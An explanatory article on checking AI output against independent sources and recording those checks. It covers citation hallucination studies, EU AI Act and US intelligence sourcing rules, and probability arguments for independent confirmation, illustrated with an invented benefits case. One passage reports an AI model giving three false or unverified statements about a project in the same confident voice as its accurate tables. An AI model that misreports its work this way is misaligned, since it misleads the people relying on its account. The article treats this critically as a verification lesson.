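# Checking AI output against several sources, and recording the checks, before consequential decisions

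## What it means to verify an AI claim and record the check

Verifying AI output means comparing it with evidence from outside the AI system before anyone acts on it. Recording the check means writing down what the comparison involved and its result. Both matter most before a consequential decision, one that materially affects someone's liberty, health, money, rights or safety, such as when a benefits officer stops a payment, a doctor changes a dose or a judge relies on a precedent. Some laws and official standards now require such checks or records.

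People were checking claims and recording their checks long before AI. Newspaper editors have long asked reporters for a second source before printing a contested fact. Intelligence analysts try to trace a report back to its original source, and financial auditors keep working papers so that a colleague who took no part in the audit can follow what they examined and concluded.

A person checks claims, which are single statements that are either true or false. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is a claim, but "The patient needs careful handling" is too vague to be one until somebody makes it more precise. A two-page AI summary of a medical file may easily contain sixty claims, and a doctor who reads it and finds it sensible may not have checked any of them.

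### Why an AI answer is not a source

A primary source is the document, dataset or witness in which a fact first appears. For a blood test result, that is the laboratory's report rather than the discharge letter that mentions it. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce likely continuations of text. Its statement about a blood test may match the laboratory's report because the surrounding software fetched the report and the model copied the figure, but it may also match no document.

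*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fabricate references. When a user asks for a citation, a model without a search tool combines author names, title words and journal names that tend to occur together, rather than looking one up. Because references follow a rigid format, the result looks just like a real one. Researchers call such output a hallucination.

How often AI invents references now depends heavily on the model. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court cases and checked the sections of law that each one cited from memory against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, cited 6,157 sections, and all of them existed. Of the sections cited by Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, 53% did not exist. The claim that AI makes up its references is therefore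 out of date for the best models on this task, but still fair for some cheap ones. A person reading a printed summary often does not know which kind of model wrote it.

Many systems now search the web or a store of documents and attach links to what they find. Their typical error is now to cite a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then fetched the cited pages. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. The scoring was strict, so a claim also failed if the page was silent or unclear on the point. Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, do better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*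 (2026) found nearly one claim in nine unsupported, though the sources were mostly credible.

Some errors arise when text passes through several AI components in turn. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. The study tested each component of three research systems against the text it had received. Components that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in under 1% of sampled sentences at best and about 15% at worst. A component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. In the two systems built on stronger models, most mistakes by the earlier components were statements that their input did not support, while most mistakes by the component that assembled the final report were in citations. A summary that merges forty documents from a case file probably deserves more suspicion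 than an extract from one of them.

An AI's tone does not reliably indicate whether its claims are correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files, along with three false or unverified statements about how the project worked, all in the same confident voice. The researcher noticed an inconsistency and opened the files. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why correct figures are poor evidence that the statements accompanying them are true.

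### Existence, support and truth

Verifying a claim that cites a source means checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists, and software can do much of that checking. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems had probably never existed, since the links were dead and a public web archive had no record of them. When the researchers gave three models a small tool for testing links, confirmed dead addresses fell to below 1% of those cited. These checks don't show whether the live pages support what the models wrote.

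Court filings show the difference well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort false legal citations into five kinds, with examples from American cases:

- The case does not exist. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such decision.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another.
- The case is right, but the page given does not contain the passage.
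- The quotation is not in the case. A plaintiff quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision in which the sentence does not appear.
- The case is real but does not stand for the point. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamatory words, a matter the decision does not discuss.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an essay for general readers, the same three researchers explain that a database lookup exposes a missing case or a mismatched name, but someone has to open the decision to find the other three kinds of error. Outside law and science, there may be no database to search. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that nobody maintains a citation index for factual claims in clinical notes.

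A claim can be false even when its source exists and supports it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a case that Thailand's Supreme Court decided in 2014. An insured woman had died leaving no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the social security fund. Today's text of the relevant section lets siblings inherit when there are no closer heirs, but the text that governed the case did not. A model given today's text wrongly answered that the sister should receive the money, while the same model given the older text answered correctly. A checker who looked up the section in the current statute would have found that it was genuine and supported the answer, and would have approved a mistake. This problem is common in law. Of 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, about half cite provisions that the legislature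 has since amended or repealed. Sources can also contain errors, as when a clerk mistypes a date of birth.

Even when the claims are complete and true, the conclusion may not follow from them, so somebody still has to judge the step from the facts to the decision. In the Thai study, commercial models that were given the sections the court had relied on reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers.

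### Independent sources and circular reporting

Any one source can be wrong, so checkers look for a second, independent source, meaning one whose errors do not come from the same origin as the first's. Suppose two neighbours tell a man that the pharmacy shuts at noon on Friday. He has two reports if each neighbour read the sign on the door, but only one if both read the same group message, because a typo in that message would have misled them both. When several sources appear to agree but all trace back to one, the false confirmation is called circular reporting. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger seemed to reach intelligence agencies from several sources, but much of the reporting traced back to forged documents. How much a second source adds depends on how independent it is, and probability theory can express this exactly.

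AI output can create new loops, in which sources seem to confirm one another but only repeat the same claim. Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of scientific papers took in about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Some of these now have entries in Google Scholar, an academic search engine that lists cited works even when it has no copy of them. Someone who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed, and perhaps cited by several papers. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed the same title cited consistently across several papers, which is one reason to read their figure as a low estimate. The only way to confirm that a work exists is to open it. A loop can also form within one office. If a caseworker drafts a letter from an AI summary and a colleague copies the letter into a note, all three documents count as one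 source because they all rest on the summary.

### Logs, records, trails and certificates

Four kinds of paperwork can come out of all this, and people often confuse them.

A system log is a record that software makes automatically. An AI tool's log might include the user's prompt, the output, the model version and the time. The idea comes from computer security. *Audit Trails*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that the entry for an event show when it happened, which user and program were involved, and the result.

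A verification record is a person's written account of a check. It includes the claim, the source opened, the result, the reason for accepting or rejecting the claim, the checker's name and the time. A log can't supply the reason, because software can record that someone opened a document but not what they concluded from it.

An audit trail consists of system logs and verification records that together are complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct how a decision was made. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, also defines an audit trail by whether it allows reconstruction, but its glossary uses the term as another name for a log. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue for the wider meaning, with approvals and reasons stored alongside the technical data. In their example,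 doctors at a hospital group use an AI tool to draft visit notes. Months later, a safety team notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results, many in cases with AI-drafted notes. To find out whether the tool contributed, the team needs to know which version was running, how it was configured, and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unedited. In many organisations, those details are scattered across vendor documents, settings files and emails.

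A certification is a signed statement that checking took place, without the details of the checking.

### One claim, checked and recorded

The following case is invented. A benefits agency pays a higher mobility allowance to people who cannot walk more than 50 metres without stopping. An AI tool has summarised Ms Halloran's 140-page file for Daniel Reyes, the officer who must decide whether to renew her allowance. One sentence of the summary reads: "Consultant confirms claimant walks 200 metres unaided (letter, 12 March 2026)." If that is true, she loses the allowance.

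Reyes opens the letter. The consultant wrote that Ms Halloran manages about 20 metres with a frame before resting, and that the goal of her rehabilitation is 200 metres unaided by September. The letter is real and contains the 200-metre figure, but the summary reports a goal as a finding. Reyes then looks for other evidence of how far Ms Halloran can walk. Her family doctor also gives 20 metres, in a letter that quotes the consultant. A physiotherapist who tested her walking in April stopped the test at 24 metres.

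| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, word for word | "Consultant confirms claimant walks 200 metres unaided (letter, 12 March 2026)." |
| Origin | AI summary, paragraph 6, generated 11 May 2026 at 09:14, tool version 3.2 |
| Source cited | Consultant's letter, 12 March 2026, document 31, page 2; opened |
| Does it exist? | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | No. About 20 metres with a frame; 200 metres is the goal for September |
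| Other sources opened | Physiotherapist's walking test, 20 April, document 38: 24 metres with a frame. Family doctor's letter, 2 April, document 35: repeats document 31, not counted |
| Is the claim true? | No, according to documents 31 and 38 |
| Result | Rejected. Replaced with "Walks 20 to 24 metres with a frame before resting" |
| Reason | Summary gives a rehabilitation goal as a present ability. Physiotherapist measured the distance separately |
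| Checked by | D. Reyes, 14 May 2026, 10:42 |

The exact wording of the claim matters because it may change if someone runs the tool again. The page number lets a supervisor repeat the check in a minute. The note on the family doctor's letter keeps the next reader from counting it as a third confirmation. The reason lets a reviewer challenge the judgment. She might object that both distances depend on how hard Ms Halloran tried on the day, so the letter and the test are less independent than Reyes thought.

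If one such record takes five minutes, a summary with sixty claims takes five hours, and no agency will pay for that on every file. It makes sense to write full records only for the few claims the decision depends on. Agencies usually save time instead by using a form with a single box labelled "AI summary checked against file", which someone ticks, adding a name and a date.

That tick is a certification, and an officer who read only the summary could have made the same tick. If Reyes had stopped the allowance and Ms Halloran had appealed, the appeal panel could not have told from the tick whether he had opened the consultant's letter and misread it, relied on some other document, or opened nothing. A system log might show that he had document 31 on his screen for forty seconds, but not which sentence he was checking or what he concluded. Even if Reyes catches the error, corrects the summary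 and ticks the box, the agency never learns that its software reports goals as findings, and the next officer meets the same error without warning.

### Three jobs for a record

A record of checking might prevent an error, help someone find and correct it later, or show who was responsible for it. NIST's handbook chapter gives reasons to think a record can do all three, but the chapter is advice about computer systems and includes no measurements.

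If prevention works, it works by changing the checker's behaviour. NIST reasons that people are less likely to get round a rule when they know that a log will show it. A verification record can also affect the check more directly, because Reyes would normally have to find the page to fill in its number. But if he fills it in afterwards or copies it from the AI's citation, the record won't have changed how he checked.

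An error can be corrected later only if someone reads the record. According to the NIST chapter, even the best audit trail is "of limited value without timely review", and a perfect record of Ms Halloran's case won't help her if nobody looks at it. The record also needs enough detail for a reader to repeat the check and possibly reach a different answer.

Assigning responsibility requires the least detail, just a name and a date, and the tick records both. With that record, the agency could hold Reyes to account for a wrong decision even if his managers had given him four minutes to check 140 pages.

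## What laws and official standards require

The rules that bind his agency determine whether an officer like Reyes has to record more than a tick. Most official rules on AI require the software to keep logs or the organisation to put a competent person in charge. Very few require anyone to write down how they checked a particular claim. The rule that comes closest governs American intelligence reports and dates from 2015, before people used language models to write summaries.

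### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a class that covers certain uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Some duties fall on the company that develops a system (the provider) and others on the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

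*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log has to help people notice when the system becomes risky, follow its performance after it goes on sale and monitor its daily operation. The article lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database of photographs. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

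The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. These provisions cover what overseers are able to do, but they don't require a benefits officer, for example, to open a file before she accepts an AI summary of it, or to record that she did.

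Article 14(5) is stricter. Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide, this is the only provision in the Act that requires a specific number of people. However, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can easily lead to someone losing their liberty, so much of the rule's practical effect will depend on national legislators.

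The requirement's strictness also depends on the word "separately", which the article does not define. It could mean that the second person must examine the images without knowing what the first one decided. The Act's recital on this requirement, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. So the officer who ran the search can be one of the two checkers, and the article does not expressly bar the other from hearing that officer's verdict first.

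A second officer's check does not necessarily add a second source, because both officers may compare the same blurred still with the same photograph, and a poor image can mislead them both. The European Commission's *Article 26* goes a little further for police searches of recorded footage. Police may not take a decision that harms a person's legal position "based solely on the output" of the system, so they need some other evidence. The article does not specify what kind, or whether two officers' agreement that the faces look alike would be enough.

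If police arrested a man on a false match that two officers had confirmed, the log would include the time, the database, the image and both officers' names, but it would not have to include what either officer compared, how long they looked or why they were satisfied.

Article 19, which DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* reproduces, requires providers to keep such logs if they are under the provider's control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A claimant who loses an allowance in May and gets an appeal hearing in December may therefore find that the agency has lawfully deleted the log, unless the agency decided that the tool's purpose called for a longer period.

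Regulators are the main outside readers of these records. Police must document each search of recorded footage in the relevant police file and show it on request to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Police may leave out sensitive operational data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. Deployers must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but neither Article 12 nor Article 26 gives those people access to the log.

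None of these duties applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that installs a tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires any logs.

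The Act may not cover a tool like the one Reyes used. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, and a provider might argue that software that only summarises a file qualifies. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment, and national authorities should be able to ask for it.

### American intelligence directives

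US intelligence agencies have had common written standards for analysis and sourcing since 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued the current versions in 2015.

The first directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider plausible alternatives. When they state a likelihood, they must use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst might think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests entirely on one informant. To keep readers from confusing the two, ICD 203 forbids analysts to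 put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, applies to the kinds of report each agency designates. Analysts must add an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, its date, the page number if there is one, and a reference precise enough for a reader to retrieve it. Analysts should cite the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form, which guards against circular reporting.

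ICD 206 strongly encourages a summary statement of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, including which of them meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. An analyst writing that statement has to consider whether the sources are independent, but the directive gives no test for independence. It also sets no minimum number of sources and doesn't require a second checker.

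The agency keeps the finished report, with its endnotes, as a document of record. If a source, such as a web post or a phone call, might vanish, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For forecasts that cover a stated period, it keeps the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Readers with the right clearance can follow the endnotes back to the sources, but the public can't because agencies remove the sourcing before they release a report.

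An endnote makes a check easy to repeat, but it doesn't prove anyone did one. In Ms Halloran's case, an analyst could turn the AI's citation into a complete endnote without noticing that the letter gives 200 metres as a goal.

ODNI has since added a standard, dated December 2024, for how analysts cite material from AI tools, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the citation must help readers judge the output, with details such as the model version and the prompt. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard* gives a sample citation in which the prompt asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The sample shows the prompt but not whether anyone checked the output against the magazine.

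Another directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff accountable for conclusions they draw with AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and, as far as practical, keep data traceable from input to output. They must also tell users how to give feedback on the AI's performance, and respond to that feedback. This could solve a problem in Reyes's office, where one officer corrects a summary but nobody fixes the software.

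### Rules for other US agencies

For civilian agencies, the main rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes the office's memoranda on AI as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The current memorandum appears to be M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and gives similar guidance, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

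OMB memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the term covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and arrange human oversight. National Law Review adds that agencies must offer remedies or appeals to the people affected. OMB requires agencies to stop using any system whose risks they cannot properly reduce.

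The resulting paperwork is mostly about AI systems. An impact assessment records the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects and costs, and an independent review, according to the compliance firm FairNow. Agencies had until April 2026, a period of 365 days, to document their compliance, and they must publish any waivers they grant, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency could complete all of this for a summarising tool without any record of a caseworker checking a summary against its source document.

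OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers agencies' purchases of language models. It gave agencies until March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate its unbiased AI principles. It expires two years after it was issued unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* covers when AI material counts as a federal record, which affects how long an agency keeps it. Prompts and outputs probably count if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. A system log of queries and results, which the guidance calls an "audit trail", does not become a federal record merely because the AI system retains it, but it does if the agency captures it for a purpose such as investigating an employee.

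Federal agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An AI summary used only to draft a decision letter could count as intermediary, although a summary placed in the case file might have to be kept longer. If the agency destroyed the summary, an appeal panel would have the letter's version of the claim but could not see what the tool had written.

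### The rules side by side

| Rule | Checkers | Second source | What the record contains | Minimum retention | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Competent overseer; no number | Not required | System log of events | Six months, subject to other laws | Provider, deployer, regulators |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Two, "separately", with exceptions | Police searches of footage: decision may not rest solely on output | Times, database, matched input, names of checkers | Six months for logs, subject to other laws | Same; police may withhold sensitive operational data |
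| ICD 203 and ICD 206 | No number | Not required; summary of corroboration encouraged | Source and page behind each judgment, source quality, likelihood | One year for sources that may vanish; report kept as document of record | Cleared readers; no sourcing in public versions |
| M-25-21 | Human oversight; independent review of the system | Not required | Tests, impact assessment, waivers | Depends on federal records schedules | OMB; the public sees inventories and waivers |

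The EU biometric rule and the American ICD 206 each require part of a verification record. The EU log records who checked a match, but not what evidence they looked at beyond the match itself. Endnotes under ICD 206 cite the evidence for a claim without recording who compared the two. Neither rule requires the checker's reason for accepting the claim. Some rules for particular professions require more in some respects, such as court orders that make lawyers certify their citations, standards for auditors' working papers, and police policies that require more than a face match before an arrest.

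### Light duties or strict ones

The usual argument for light duties is that compliance is a burden. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on M-25-21 presents it as a relief that agencies will account for AI through their existing IT process, without "new layers of approvals". The European Union gave a related reason for its 2026 amendments, saying that delays to technical standards and national supervisory bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

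Checks also take time that an agency may not have. ICD 206 therefore lets analysts send out an urgent report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. That works for a report, which readers can correct later, but adding the sourcing afterward would be of little use to someone who was detained for those 30 days.

Data protection is a more principled objection to keeping detailed records, because they can do harm. A log of face searches contains images of people the system matched, including those it matched wrongly, and a full record of how Reyes checked Ms Halloran's claim contains her medical details. Article 26 therefore lets data protection law override the six-month minimum. It also requires police to delete the personal data linked to a search of footage if a judge or other authority refuses to authorise the search.

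One argument for strict duties is the harm a mistake can do. The recital behind the two-person rule cites the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match. Another is the practical need for adequate proof of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Even these measures would have missed the error in Ms Halloran's file, because a fluent summary with one false sentence doesn't look abnormal.

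Strict duties need not cover every sentence. ICD 206 requires an endnote where a judgment depends on a source, and warns against exhaustive lists. A benefits agency could likewise keep records only for the claims that a decision depends on. But it handles far more cases than an intelligence analyst writes reports, so even three records per file would produce a large number of records.

These texts establish what an agency must do and what an inspector can ask to see, but they are not evidence that people check AI output well, or at all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that a hospital had appointed an overseer and kept its logs. To learn whether the overseer catches mistakes, the inspector would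 need a test such as planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the overseer misses.

ICD 203 requires some measurement of whether intelligence agencies follow its standards. Each agency must regularly grade its own reports against them, and ODNI reviews reports from across the agencies and prepares its findings for Congress. There will be no compliance with the EU's two-person rule to measure before December 2027.

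## What probability theory says a second source adds

The EU's two-person rule is based on an old intuition that two people are less likely than one to make the same mistake. Under simple assumptions, a short calculation shows how much less likely.

### One confirmation, then another

Suppose an AI tool produces 20,000 claims and 10% of them are false. An officer looks up each claim in a source that confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The source confirms 17,100 of the 18,000 true claims and 100 of the 2,000 false ones. Of the 17,200 confirmed claims, 100 (0.58%) are false.

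Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(false, given a confirmation) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.860 = 0.0058

The officer then checks the confirmed claims against a second source, which is just as accurate as the first and fully independent of it. It confirms 16,245 of the 17,100 true claims (95%) and 5 of the 100 false ones (5%). Only 0.03% of the claims that pass both checks are false.

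Suppose instead that the second source repeats the first one's answer 60% of the time and reaches its own answer the other 40%. If the first source has confirmed a claim, the second also confirms it with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.62 if it is false. So the second source also confirms 62 of the 100 false claims.

| Claims that pass | True | False | Share false |
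|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| One confirmation | 17,100 | 100 | 0.58% |
| Two, fully independent | 16,245 | 5 | 0.03% |
| Two, the second repeating the first 60% of the time | 16,758 | 62 | 0.37% |

An independent second source catches 95 of the 100 remaining errors, while the partial copy catches 38. A confirmation from either source appears in the case file as a second tick, but one from the independent source multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), while one from the partial copy multiplies them by only about 1.6 (0.98 / 0.62).

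The independent source also leaves more true claims for someone to investigate further. It fails to confirm 855 true claims that had passed the first check, compared with 342 for the partial copy.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) works through a similar case with weaker evidence, in which two friends each predict a storm. The first friend's prediction raises the listener's belief in a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends saw different forecasts, and to 76% if they saw the same one. Dependence doesn't always weaken evidence, though. When nobody knows whether an instrument works, repeated positive results from it can be stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two instruments, because the repetition suggests that the instrument isn't producing noise.

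### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 90% of the time, and in a group of nine, 98%.

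The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the majority is almost sure to show the bias, but only if the tosses are independent. If eight voters copy the ninth, their votes amount to one toss, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single voter.

The theorem can also fail when checkers don't copy each other but the same claims mislead most of them. Suppose 80% of claims are straightforward and each checker gets 95% of them right, while the other 20% are misleading and each checker gets only 20% of those right. Each checker is then right 80% of the time overall. A panel of nine, voting without any contact, gets nearly all the straightforward claims right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its majority is also right about 80% of the time, almost no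 better than one checker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts." The Thai inheritance case was a misleading claim of this sort, and a larger panel consulting today's statute would have been even more likely to approve the wrong answer.

### The effective number of votes

Error correlation measures how strongly two checkers tend to be wrong about the same items. It is 0 when one checker's mistakes give no clue to the other's, and 1 when both are wrong about exactly the same items. The average correlation can be used to calculate a panel's effective number of votes, which is the number of independent opinions the panel is worth.

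Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that it is right. The variance of a single vote, a measure of how much chance affects it, is p(1 − p). Averaging k independent votes cuts the variance to p(1 − p)/k, because some errors cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less well, so with an average correlation of r the variance is p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A panel of n independent voters would have the same variance if

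n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to panels of AI models. As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |

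At a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured among nine language models, a hundred checkers would be worth fewer than two and a half independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) also concluded that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula is exact for the variance but only approximate for the accuracy of a majority vote. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the accuracy from the variance by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve, which is a rough assumption for a panel of two or three. The formula also uses a single average across all pairs of checkers, so it can mislead when some pairs are much more alike than others.

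Copying makes sources correlated. In the Bayes example, the second source copied the first 60% of the time, which makes r 0.6 and the pair worth 1.25 votes. If voters instead copy an outside "opinion leader" who is as accurate as they are, each with probability π, the correlation between any two of them is π² (Karge 2026, *Bridging Dependence*). Two officers who each adopt a supervisor's view 60% of the time have a correlation of 0.36, because the shared view links their answers only when both adopt it.

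### Why sources go wrong together

Sources often share errors because they share an origin, as with the family doctor's letter that quoted Ms Halloran's consultant. AI models can share errors because they learn from the same text. In early 2024 a Swedish team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are not peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. Chatbots began suggesting it to users, though only after ruling out likelier causes. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, according to Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who led the experiment, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A doctor who consulted two chatbots and that paper might count three sources for a condition that one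 team had made up.

People can also pass errors to one another. In a primed check, the second checker has already heard the answer, as when a nurse reads out the dose she has calculated and asks a colleague to confirm it. If the colleague agrees without redoing the calculation, she is copying the first nurse's answer, including any error in it.

The search itself is a less obvious link between sources, because a checker who builds a search from the claim tends to find the source the claim came from. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, their opinions differed in the direction of the assigned phrase. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, had the same effect on four topics.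 When people chose their own search terms for a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the terms tended to reflect what they already believed, though only 8% said they were trying to confirm it.

Searching can even leave people worse off than not checking. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news stories and encouraged a random half to search online first. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. In a second experiment, people judged a false story before and after searching. Of those who had first called it false, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had first called it true switched to false. One likely reason is that low-quality outlets reuse each other's stories, so a search on a false story's distinctive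 wording returns more copies of it. An officer with a complete case file is better placed than these members of the public, who were searching the open web. But if Reyes had searched Ms Halloran's file for "200 metres", he might have found only the consultant's letter. A search for "walking" would have been more likely to find the physiotherapist's test.

### When every source descends from one document

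If every source copies the same document, r is 1 and a panel of any size is worth one vote. In the Bayes example, a second source that always repeats the first confirms the same claims, so 0.58% of the confirmed claims are still false, no matter how many such sources are added.

A second reader of the consultant's letter can still be useful, because two people who read it separately may catch each other's misreadings. But they can't catch the consultant's mistakes if nothing on the page reveals them. If 2% of such letters contain a mistake of this kind, no number of careful readers can get the error rate below 2%. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtrooms and many expert panels are in this position. Condorcet's model treats each juror as having independent evidence of the truth, but these jurors all depend on the same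 body of evidence.

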